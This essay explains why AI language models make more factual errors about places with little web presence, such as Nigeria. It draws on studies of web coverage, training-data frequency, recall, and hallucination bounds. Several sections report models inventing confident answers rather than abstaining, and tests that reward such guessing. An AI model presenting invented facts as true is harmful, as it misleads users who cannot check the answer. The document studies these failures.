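# Factual errors about places with little online presence, and who bears their cost

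## How unevenly the web describes the world

AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of their facts from text on the web, which has far more about France than about Chad. The models make more errors about places the web covers less, and a reader who does not already know the place is unlikely to notice the errors.

A country's total fertility rate is the number of children an average woman would have over her lifetime at a given year's birth rates. For the United States, a federal agency publishes the 2023 figure, and newspapers, encyclopedia articles and homework sites repeat it. Nigeria's official figure for that year is also public, but it is in a table inside a long PDF report. A chatbot asked for both figures may get the United States right but, for Nigeria, give a figure from an older survey or one that matches no source. It may instead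 say that it does not know, or it may search the web, find the report and get both right.

In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 100 questions about population and health statistics, repeating each question for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the models averaged about 50% correct on the United States, 49% on the United Kingdom and 20% on Nigeria. No model scored above 31% on Nigeria in any language.

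### How a model picks up facts

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and a computer then adjusts the numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable. This is repeated over trillions of words, and the model learns facts only through these adjustments. Thousands of documents contain some version of "the capital of France is Paris", so repeated adjustments make "Paris" an overwhelmingly likely continuation. A fertility rate that appears in one table leads to very few adjustments, or none if the table isn't in the training text. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, which mostly changes how it responds and adds much less to what it has stored.

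When a model answers from the numbers it learned in training, without looking anything up, it is using recall from memory. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) contrasts this with older search systems, which return documents that a reader can inspect. Many chatbots now add retrieval: software finds documents, on the web or in a database, and gives them to the model before it answers. Retrieval can supply a fact the model didn't learn in training, but only if somebody has put the document online and the search finds it. A thin online record can therefore make errors more likely both with and without retrieval.

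A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. A model that lacks the fact can instead abstain, by declining to answer or saying "I don't know". Many tests don't distinguish between the two. NaijaFacts, for example, grades a refusal as incorrect, so the 20% on Nigeria does not mean that the models made up the other 80%. The difference matters to somebody who needs the number, because they can look elsewhere after an abstention but may put a hallucination in their report.

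A small fraction of facts appears often in web text, and most appear rarely. On a graph of facts ranked by how often they appear, the curve drops steeply and then flattens into a "long tail" of rarely mentioned people, places and facts. Every country has facts in the tail. Far more web pages name the capital of Nigeria than discuss the bylaws of a small American county. When Afolabi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 on all 54 African countries, it scored 98% on politics and 96% on culture, where the questions concern leaders, capitals and landmarks, but 26% on statistics. For a country with little web coverage, few facts beyond basics such as the capital and the president appear often.

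### What the web holds, by language and by place

The web is the largest source of training text. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a foundation that has copied large parts of the public web into an open archive since 2008. Its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. Developers filter the archive into training collections, and Common Crawl lists Google's C4 and Hugging Face's FineWeb among them.

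English is the dominant language of the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 35.9% of the usable pages in the August 2026 Common Crawl were in English only, another 25.0% mixed English with another language, and 37.3% had no English at all. Other counts differ widely. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* reports English on 49.5% of websites in August 2026, while OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* puts it at about 20% of webpages, barely ahead of Chinese at 19%. W3Techs counts sites, each of which may carry pages in many languages, whereas OBDILCI counts pages. The Common Crawl figure is the most useful of the three for understanding what models learn, because it describes the text that developers collect.

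The non-English part of the web is uneven too. FineWeb2, a collection of more than 4 billion documents in languages other than English, is 13.3% Russian and about 7% French. Africa has over 2,000 languages, but together they make up less than 0.5% of the collection, according to *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026). That figure understates how much text exists about Africa, since Nigerian newspapers publish in English and Senegalese ones in French, but it does show how little there is in the languages many Africans speak at home.

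Sorting pages by place is harder. One rough method is to look at the country endings of web addresses, such as .de for Germany. In Common Crawl's statistics for early 2026, European endings account for 29.7% of pages, Asian ones for 8.9% and African ones for 0.61%, up from 0.48% in 2019. But nearly 45% of pages end in .com or .net, which belong to no country, and plenty of African sites are surely among them. Some country endings are also used by many sites based elsewhere. In an early 2025 crawl, Common Crawl counted 5.2 million pages under .tv, which belongs to Tuvalu, a Pacific state of about 10,000 people, because video companies like the name, compared with 1.6 million under Nigeria's ending.

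Wikipedia allows a better count of content by the place it describes, since many of its articles include map coordinates. It also has more influence than its size suggests, because its open licence lets other sites copy its text. *Geographies of Digital Exclusion* (Graham and Dittus, 2022) describes material from Wikipedia's article on Jerusalem appearing on services ranging from Facebook to weather apps.

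Mark Graham, a geographer at the University of Oxford, has mapped Wikipedia with colleagues since the early 2010s. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Geographically Uneven Coverage of Wikipedia* (2014) reports that in November 2012, Africa had about 2.6% of the articles with coordinates, against 14% of the world's people and 20% of its land. Half of all such articles concerned Western and Central Europe. The New Statesman (2014) reported from the same research that Antarctica had 14,959 articles, more than any country in Africa. When Graham and Martin Dittus repeated the exercise for the Oxford Internet Institute in 2018, Antarctica still had more articles than most African countries, and Africa had almost twice Europe's population but 15% as many articles.

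The latest figure is higher but harder to interpret. In *African science and tech 'missing' from Wikipedia* (2025), Anusha Alikhan of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, says Africa accounts for around 10% of all articles and 2% of all editors. Alikhan does not explain what counts as an African article. The figure might well include articles without coordinates, such as one about a Ghanaian novelist, so the rise from 2.6% to 10% could be due as much to a different counting method as to new articles.

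There are other reasons to be cautious about article counts. The Pew Research Center's *English is the most common language on Wikipedia* points out that bots have inflated some language editions, notably those in Swedish and Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. In the 2012 data, articles about Western and Central Europe averaged 419 words, against 455 for the rest, so the favoured region was not ahead on every measure. The review *Filling in the Blanks* (2025) concludes that Wikidata, the database of structured facts that accompanies Wikipedia, typically has fuller and better content on Western cultures, but it calls the evidence for a cultural gap somewhat ambiguous.

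The imbalance is large and affects the records people most often need, including those on news, law and history. *Uneven Coverage of Natural Disasters in Wikipedia* (2020) cites a comparison of Wikipedia with a global database of terrorist attacks in 2015, which found that Wikipedia covered about 78% of the attacks in Western countries and 28% of those elsewhere. Badhe and colleagues place local statutes, the rules of lower courts and the history of regions that digitised their archives late in the long tail.

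Statistics can be online and still have little effect on what a model learns. Every answer in NaijaFacts is public, but Afolabi and colleagues suspect that the format is a problem, because training collections consist mostly of running prose and the Nigerian figures are in PDF tables. In addition, 81 of the benchmark's Nigerian items rest on a single survey report. That partly reflects what the question-writers chose to ask, but it also means that a model whose training missed that report had little chance of answering most of the test correctly.

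Page counts may become a worse guide to what people have recorded about a place, because AI now writes many pages and a town could gain hundreds of them without anyone recording a new fact about it. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of usable pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages without English. It was highest on the least-connected sites, those of small businesses and local organisations, which hold a good deal of local detail.

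### Population, income and web presence

A place's web presence is how often the place and facts about it appear in the online text that models learn from. It partly tracks the place's size and wealth but is not the same as either.

The number of web pages per person varies widely between countries. In its early 2025 crawl, Common Crawl found 1.55 million pages under Iceland's country ending and 1.59 million under Nigeria's. Iceland has about 400,000 people and Nigeria well over 200 million, so there were roughly four pages for each Icelander and one for every 150 Nigerians. That is about a 600-fold difference, and it would remain large even if .com had many times more Nigerian pages than Icelandic ones.

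Income alone does not explain how many Wikipedia articles cover a country. Qatar, like Iceland, has a small population, and it is very wealthy and well connected, yet it has far fewer articles than a statistical model predicts. *What explains the worldwide patterns in user-generated geographical content?* (Graham, 2014) describes the model, in which population, broadband access and the number of Wikipedia edits made from inside the country account for much of the difference between countries. Most of the Middle East and North Africa, including the United Arab Emirates, also falls below its predicted number of articles.

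Income also fails in the other direction. Ukraine is much poorer than Sweden or Switzerland, but in the same 2025 crawl its country ending had 18.9 million pages, more than either of theirs. (Ukraine has several times as many people, so per person it is behind.)

Graham explains the remaining differences by arguing that places already written about attract more coverage. Wikipedia bans original research and asks editors to cite sources, so a town with no books or maps about it is hard to write about. Editors also find it easier to improve an existing article than to start one. Places with active editors and plenty of published material, such as Britain, Sweden, Germany and Japan, therefore get further ahead. This interpretation would explain why wealth and internet connections have not been enough to close the gap, though the regression does not prove it.

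Studies often group countries by income or into a Global North and a Global South, a rough division into richer and poorer countries that varies between studies. An income grouping puts Qatar beside Sweden, whatever their web presence. A gap between such groups may therefore come from web presence or from something else associated with wealth, such as how a statistical office publishes its tables. More web presence also doesn't always bring more accuracy. The United States is far more prominent online than the United Kingdom, but the models in NaijaFacts scored almost the same on both.

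### Errors about a place and errors given to its people

Suppose a journalist in Boston and a nurse in Ibadan, a city in southwestern Nigeria, type the same English question about child mortality in Nigeria and get the same wrong number. This is an error about a place, and it does not depend on who asked. Suppose instead that both ask about child mortality in the United States, but the nurse writes in Yorùbá and only the nurse gets a wrong answer. The model could supply the correct fact but gave it only to the journalist. This failure need not have anything to do with the amount of web text about Nigeria.

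Public discussion of AI working badly for Africa tends to combine errors about a place with errors that reach particular users. Afolabi and colleagues designed NaijaFacts to separate them by writing every question in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Yorùbá, Igbo and Hausa. Comparing countries within one language shows the knowledge effect, their term for the error about a place, which was 30 percentage points in English. Comparing languages within one country shows the language effect, one way errors reach particular users, which was at most 9 points on Nigerian questions. They note that another team, testing everyday African culture, found that language was the bigger obstacle. They think models have learned a good deal about culture, so performance can drop when the language changes, but mostly never learned the official figures.

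The two kinds of error overlap in practice because people ask about where they live. A model could give everyone identical answers and still serve the nurse worse than the journalist, because more of the nurse's questions are about Nigeria. A test that compared the model's answers to the same general-knowledge questions from both users would not detect this difference.

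## How repetition in training text affects what a model can recall

A language model is more likely to answer a question correctly if many of its training documents contain the answer. Researchers established this with models from about 2022, and it mostly holds for newer ones, but the explanation has changed. In one large test, the strongest models of early 2026 had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts, including obscure ones, but often failed to produce them when asked. This may not hold for facts that appear only in a PDF table or a local newspaper.

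### Counting the documents behind a question

The best-known evidence comes from Kandpal, Deng and colleagues' *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023). For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found these documents by running an entity linker, software that recognises names of people, places and things, over 2.1 terabytes of text from five collections.

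They then tested models trained on this text. The largest, BLOOM-176B, is an open model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It answered about 25% of questions correctly when ten documents mentioned both names, and over 55% when 10,000 did.

The counts are rough, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying where Dante was born. When the researchers read a sample of 300 documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. A count of ten documents may therefore include only three or four that state the fact.

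The researchers also counted documents that mention only one of the two names. Accuracy rose with that count overall, but not for questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents. General coverage of a country may therefore do little to help a model recall a specific fact about it. A model won't learn Nigeria's fertility rate from a thousand news stories that mention the country if none of them gives the rate.

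Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder by measuring human accuracy on one of the question sets. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, but they had the relevant Wikipedia passage in front of them. The comparison therefore shows that the rare questions are not confusing or badly worded, though it is little evidence of how hard the facts are to remember.

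Their retraining experiment is more convincing. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a filtered collection of web pages. They then chose 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document that mentioned both names, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few, so the deletions made little difference there. Since both models answered the same questions, difficulty can't explain the drop. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, but that made it only slightly worse overall.

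Collecting more text of the same kind would probably not help much, because a bigger web crawl mostly adds pages about places that already have plenty. Questions with many relevant documents in one of the five collections tended to have many in the others too, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

### How many times a model needs to see a fact

Nobody can count exactly how often a real fact appears in trillions of words, so researchers insert invented facts into the training text a known number of times. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, a 2024 paper, describes doing this with passages about fictional people and things. After the model trains on a passage, the probability it assigns to the right answer rises over several steps, but some of that gain fades as the model trains on other text. Repetition probably helps partly by renewing the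 gain before it disappears.

Lu and Zhang (2026) measured this effect in a very small model in *What the Loss Curve Misses*. They mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into educational web pages, with each person's biography appearing between 1 and 256 times, and then asked the model for details such as a person's employer or city of birth. The model rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from about 20% to about 80% as exposures increased from roughly 10 to 100. The model would have had almost no chance of learning a fact that appeared only once in training, which is the kind the singleton rate counts.

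Other experiments put the number of exposures higher. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, a 2026 paper that used models with 360 million parameters, accuracy on invented facts rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), models stored about two bits of information per parameter after 1,000 exposures. That paper suggests that the capital of the United States might appear 1,000 times in one pass through Wikipedia and a million times in one pass through Common Crawl.

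The experiments agree that a handful of mentions improves a small model's recall very little, while the next hundred improve it a lot. None of these numbers is a threshold for a commercial chatbot, because chatbots are thousands of times larger than the models tested and larger models generally need fewer exposures. The invented biographies also repeated a few sentence patterns, whereas the web words the same fact in many ways.

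Badhe and colleagues review several reasons why rare facts do so badly:

- Later adjustments for common material can overwrite the few that a rare fact produces.
- Models store more facts than they have room to keep separate, so facts overlap and interfere with each other, and the rare ones suffer most.
- A model can often reduce its prediction error by learning what is typical. For a fertility rate, that might be a plausible number for West Africa instead of Nigeria's actual figure.
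- When the model writes its answer, the software commonly discards low-probability words, and the correct one may be among them.

Developers can weaken a model's recall of rare facts without noticing. To save computing power, some now train models with 4-bit numbers, which are much less precise than the usual 16-bit ones. In Lu and Zhang's web-text experiment, a 4-bit model needed 1.52 times as many exposures to match the recall of a 16-bit one. Yet its validation loss was only about 2% higher. Validation loss, the usual measure of training quality, is the average error in predicting unseen text, and rare facts make up so little of that text that losing them hardly changes the average.

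Adding documents about a neglected place later may not fully close the gap either. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, a 2026 paper, examines models that continued training on new material about countries, cities and other subjects. How often a name had appeared in the original training text was the best predictor of whether the model learned the new facts. For rare names, the gains were small and short-lived, and the models never learned some facts. Even for common names, the models soon lost much of what they had gained, so this method of updating worked poorly for both groups.

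### How often models name a country

Training text also influences which countries a model mentions. In *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023) gave ten models 955 variations of the sentence opening "I live in" and computed the probability that each of 127 countries would come next. They compared the results with each country's share of the English-speaking population. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers.

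A model "erases" a country if the country's share of the world's English speakers is more than three times the probability the model gives it. All ten models erased Nigeria, Pakistan, Uganda, Madagascar and Eswatini, and none erased any of 105 other countries.

To find out why, the researchers counted country names in the Pile, a public collection of training text. Their erasure score is the sum, over all erased countries, of each country's real share times the logarithm of that share divided by the model's probability. A score of zero means no erasure. GPT-NeoX, which was trained on the Pile, scored 0.46 against the population figures but only 0.08 against the Pile's own country mentions. Those mentions also scored 0.46 against the population figures, so the model had in effect copied the imbalance in its training text.

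Making the models larger hardly changed this, whereas larger models did answer more of Kandpal and colleagues' questions. A larger model may therefore recall more about Pakistan and still rarely mention it. A model can also mention countries more often without recalling more about them. Schwöbel and colleagues greatly reduced erasure in GPT-2 with a little extra training on the population shares, which taught it nothing else about the countries. Their score therefore measures visibility, not accuracy. They also did not retrain a model on text with different country counts, so their evidence about the cause is a close match between two distributions. Part of the effect may come from how models split names into pieces. "Uganda" becomes three ("U", "g" and "anda"), and multiplying the probabilities of several pieces tends to give a lower probability for the whole name.

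How often a name appears can also affect factual answers directly, at least early in training. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) studies how OLMo-2, an open model, answers questions that compare two things, such as the areas of two countries. In an early phase, the model's answers follow how often the names occur, a pattern that appeared within the first 200 training steps for seven of nine kinds of comparison. A finished chatbot is far past that stage, though it might conceivably still do something similar for countries it has learned little about.

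### Larger and newer models

Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rose by about the same number of points with each tenfold increase in a model's parameters. They extended this trend to estimate how many parameters a model would need to match human accuracy. Their introduction mentions one quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>), and their detailed calculation for BLOOM gives over one quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>). DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the largest open models of 2026, has 1.6 trillion. Both estimates assume that the trend continues unchanged for models thousands or even millions of times larger than BLOOM, so they are best read as a sign that scale alone improved accuracy on rare facts very slowly.

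In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 38 newer models. They asked each model for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, then scored whether the references were real and relevant. They used the number of published works on a topic as a proxy for how often it appears in training text. Across the 16 models in their main analysis, model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in scores. According to their fitted curve, having ten times as many works on a topic raises scores about as much as doubling the size of the model.

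DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the second topic. That is much less than the 2023 forecast, but about 30 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

This comparison has two problems. First, the tasks are not equally hard. Any ten of 1.2 million works will do for climate change, while for rural dropout the model must come up with nearly a third of everything published. Second, these two topics are the extremes. Across all 24 topics, the correlation between frequency and DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores was only 0.02. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the model doing well on nearly every topic, which leaves little variation to explain. If so, frequency may matter little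 for the best models until a topic becomes very obscure. It clearly did matter for most of the other models, with a median correlation of 0.55.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested more obscure facts, including the founding years of little-known institutions and the specialities of rarely cited researchers. Accuracy on 1,400 questions rose with model size across 93 open models. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved quickly at reasoning. Li argues that a model can work out a method by reasoning but has to store a fact such as a date.

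This is good evidence that better training recipes have not solved the problem. However, the link with size is partly a result of the test's design, because Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong. This removed some of the cases where size didn't help.

One finding goes more directly against the pattern. *Beyond Questions*, a 2026 paper, sorted subjects by how many statements Wikidata holds about them and concluded that the effect of popularity depends on the model. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, produced about 9% of the expected facts for popular and obscure subjects alike. The lack of a gap is not reassuring for obscure places, because the model's recall was very poor for both groups.

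### Facts that a model has stored but does not produce

All these tests score a model's answers to questions. A wrong answer could mean that the model never stored the fact, or that it stored the fact but failed to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) designed a test to tell these apart. They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, collecting over four million answers.

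One of the facts is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test whether a model had stored this, the researchers gave it the opening of the Wikipedia article, stopping just before Paterson's name, and had it continue. They also put a question after the same text. They counted the fact as "encoded", meaning stored, if the model was right more than half the time on either task.

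To test recall, they asked about the fact without giving the model the article. Two questions asked for the bassist, in different words, and two asked which band Paterson had helped to form. The model had to get all four right more than half the time. They ran the questions with and without "thinking", in which a model writes intermediate text before it answers.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled with or without thinking |
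|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98% | 72% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 62% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 57% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83% | 44% | 67% |
| Gemma3-27B | 76% | 37% | 46% |
| Gemma3-4B | 43% | 11% | 15% |

The strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without thinking. For small models such as Gemma3-4B, facts they had not encoded were still the bigger problem, and many free or cheap services run on small models.

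The researchers then compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. It recalled 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21.3 points. Among the strongest models, the recall gap often exceeded 25 points.

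Some of the difference between encoding and recall comes from how the answers were scored. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions correctly. Models are also worse at questions that reverse the order in which the article gives the fact. But when Calderon and colleagues counted only questions in the original order, GPT-5 still missed about 17% of the facts it had encoded. The stricter scoring for recall applied equally to popular and obscure facts, so it does not obviously explain the gap between them.

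Thinking helped models most with the facts they recalled worst. In models that developers had trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall without it. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20.1 points on obscure facts and 11.3 on popular ones, which cut the gap between the two from about 21 points to 12.5. Even so, the best models failed to recall 11–12% of all the facts. Simply prompting the small Gemma models to reason step by step made their answers less consistent.

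Models that can think before answering don't always do it well when they need to remember something. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that four such models did not do their best reasoning for recall unless told to think step by step, and that further training could improve it. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that thinking brings up facts that models otherwise can't reach, but that when a model invents a fact along the way, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. Thinking about a little-known town could be especially risky, because the related facts a model would use are probably obscure too.

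### Places that Wikipedia does not cover

Kandpal and colleagues found that models are less likely to answer correctly about obscure facts, and this is still true. Calderon and colleagues' results change the explanation for some errors. The assumption that a wrong answer usually means the model never stored the fact no longer holds, at least for the strongest models and for facts in Wikipedia.

However, testing a model on facts from Wikipedia works in the model's favour. Other websites copy Wikipedia's text, and developers tend to prefer it when choosing training data, so even a fact from a rarely viewed article may have appeared dozens of times in training. The test excludes villages with no article and council decisions that only one local newspaper reported.

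The test also leaves out many facts that people need about a place. Calderon and colleagues chose only facts that do not change over time, which excludes fertility rates, prices and the names of current officials. They also dropped any fact for which a web search turned up several possible answers, as often happens with poorly documented places.

So models could still be scoring low on the Nigerian statistics in NaijaFacts mostly because they haven't encoded the facts, as Afolabi and colleagues suspect. Their test can't confirm this because they asked each question without the surrounding text. One way to check would be to give a model the paragraph before a figure in the Nigerian survey report and see whether it can supply the figure. If it can't, thinking is unlikely to help much, because in Calderon and colleagues' test, thinking produced the right answer for only 5–20% of the facts that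 models had not encoded. For the rest, the model would need to retrieve the report.

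## Why models guess when they do not know

When a model lacks a fact, an invented answer usually does more harm than "I don't know", because it gives the user no reason to look elsewhere. Models guess anyway, partly because they first learn to imitate text that nearly always gives an answer, and partly because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". How often they decline to answer varies a lot, even between models that seem to have similar knowledge. When asked about a place with little web presence, some models may therefore make more false statements, while others mostly leave more questions unanswered.

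### The singleton rate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation starts with base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet gone through post-training, when developers train them further using sample conversations and ratings. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a base model's error rate depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples about that kind of fact whose question appears exactly once. If the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, the singleton rate is 20%. A base model should then hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

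The hallucinations this predicts are mostly about facts that never appear in the training text. Facts that appear exactly once are used to estimate how many are missing. If a naturalist catches 100 moths and 20 of them are the only specimen of their species, roughly 20% of the moths still to be caught belong to species not yet in the collection. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) first applied it to facts in training text.

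The 2025 paper proves that, with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- N is the number of training examples.
- W is the number of possible wrong answers, taken from the question that has the fewest. For birthdays it is 364.
- δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, δ takes all the answers that the model rates as more likely than 1/W, and compares the total probability it gives them with how often they really occur.

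Base models usually have a δ, or calibration error, close to zero. If it were large, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, and training would tend to make that correction. Calibration also leads a base model to answer rather than decline. People who write about a birthday nearly always give the date, so a model that matches their text will give one too, even for a person it has never come across.

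Suppose the training text has 100 million birthday statements from each of two invented countries, Verda and Tolma, and that 5% of Verda's and 40% of Tolma's are singletons. The 2/W term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points from each rate, and the term with N subtracts about 1.5. A perfectly calibrated base model would therefore hallucinate on at least 3% of questions about Verda and 38% of those about Tolma. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can hallucinate at a rate no higher than about the singleton rate, so these minimums can't be raised much.

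A little-covered country would have far less text than that, which weakens the guarantee. With 1 million statements from each country, the term with N grows to nearly 12 percentage points. The bound then guarantees a minimum error rate of about 28% for Tolma and none for Verda. With 10,000 statements, it guarantees no minimum for either country. The singleton rate is still a reasonable estimate of what is missing, but the theorem no longer rules out a much lower error rate.

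The bound also rests on several assumptions:

- **The facts follow no pattern.** Birthdays come close to this. Fertility rates do not, since a model can make a fair guess from the rates of neighbouring countries, although it would rarely get the exact figure.
- **Every question has many possible wrong answers.** For a yes-or-no question, W is 1 and the bound says nothing.
- **The training text is free of errors, words each fact in one way, and covers questions in the same proportions as users ask them.** None of this is realistic, but Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher still where these conditions fail.

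Real models probably have higher error rates on places with little coverage than the bound implies. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on facts that appear more than once in the training data, and suggested that such errors may come from limits on what a model can store. Models often need many repetitions to learn a fact, so a country could have a low singleton rate even if most of its facts appear too rarely for a model to learn them.

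### What later training can change

The bound does not make hallucination inevitable for a finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of human text. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, also says hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain.

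Post-training won't teach a model most of Tolma's missing birthdays, but it can get the model to say "I don't know" instead of inventing dates. This worsens the model's calibration. Kalai and Vempala cite GPT-4, whose probabilities on a multiple-choice test matched its accuracy closely before post-training and less closely afterwards.

Poor calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, assume that all statements outside a model's training text are equally likely to be true as far as the model can tell. Under that assumption, a model that produces new statements will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training text alone will not stop it. The assumption leaves out a model's ability to work out true statements by reasoning, so the result applies best to facts such as birthdays, which nobody can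 work out.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training can teach models to decline, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because the tests developers use to compare them reward it. Suppose a model's best guess at a Tolman mayor's birthday has a 10% chance of being right. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, guessing scores 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero. Any chance of being right makes guessing the better strategy, so a model that always guesses will, on average, outscore an otherwise identical one that sometimes answers "I don't know."

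They checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades responses on a scale, but its instructions may lead graders to score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. NaijaFacts also marks refusals as incorrect, so a developer tuning a model to score higher on questions about Nigeria would have the same reason to encourage guessing.

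Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing useful, a guess still scores at least as well as admitting failure, and searches are more likely to find nothing about places with few documents online. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

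The arithmetic is sound, but it is less certain how much of models' guessing it explains. The 2025 paper has no experiment comparing models trained under different scoring rules. In a Nature article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) again argue that both next-word prediction and accuracy-based tests reward unwarranted guessing.

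### Confident errors after post-training

Some evidence suggests that post-training makes models more confident in their wrong answers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 trivia questions to five open base models and their post-trained versions. They measured confidence as the average probability a model gave to the pieces of words in its answer. The base models gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with at least 95% confidence, while the post-trained versions gave between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. These errors were most common for subjects of middling to low popularity, with between 10 and 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month.

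The multiples exaggerate the problem somewhat, because post-training also made the models more confident in their correct answers. The share of highly confident answers that were wrong is more informative. By Huang and colleagues' counts, it was 3–4% for the base models and 11–26% for the post-trained ones. The base models were about as accurate as their probabilities implied, as Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts, but the post-trained models were not.

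Huang and colleagues counted confident errors after each stage of training for one family of models based on Llama 3.1. The base model made 63, and the count rose to 258 after training on sample conversations, 621 after training on people's preferences and 852 after the final stage. That last stage gives a reward only when a checker marks an answer as correct, which resembles the scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise. The increase fits the incentive argument, although the stages also differed in their training material.

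The study has other weaknesses. All five pairs are small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The paper's tables also give different counts for some base models, such as 97 confident errors for Mistral-7B in one and 63 in another, so the exact multiples are unreliable. Most importantly, the questions asked only for a name, which left little room to decline. The study also measured confidence by internal probability, but users see the model's wording, which may not sound as confident.

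When Huang and colleagues told one model to express uncertainty, confident errors fell by only 5.6%, and the model kept just 65% of its correct answers. Asking again doesn't expose many of the errors either. When the researchers sampled more responses, the post-trained models kept giving the same false answer for about 68% of their confident errors.

### Obscure subjects and invented ones

A model can decline at the right times only if something in it distinguishes facts it has stored from facts it hasn't. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HALLUHARD* with 350 short questions. For artworks and research papers, they asked the same templated questions about real but obscure items, such as works shown in local galleries, and about items they had made up. The models declined more readily on the made-up items and struggled more with the real ones.

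Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves just enough trace in training text for a guess to have some chance of being right, while a made-up item leaves none. A small town could be like the obscure item, because its name may appear in postcode lists and election results while its water charges appear in one council document. If the explanation is correct, a model could be more likely to invent an answer about a town with a little coverage than about one with none. This is an inference from art and research papers, because the geography questions did not compare obscure places with made-up ones.

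Models don't reliably decline to describe invented subjects either. *Beyond Questions* asked three models for everything they knew about 100 things that do not exist, including a "Valdora Strait", and told them to return an empty list if they didn't know the subject. GPT-5.4 still made statements about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91.

Thinking before answering can help, but not in every model. On Fan and colleagues' short questions, GPT-5.2 declined much more often with thinking than without, especially on obscure items. DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

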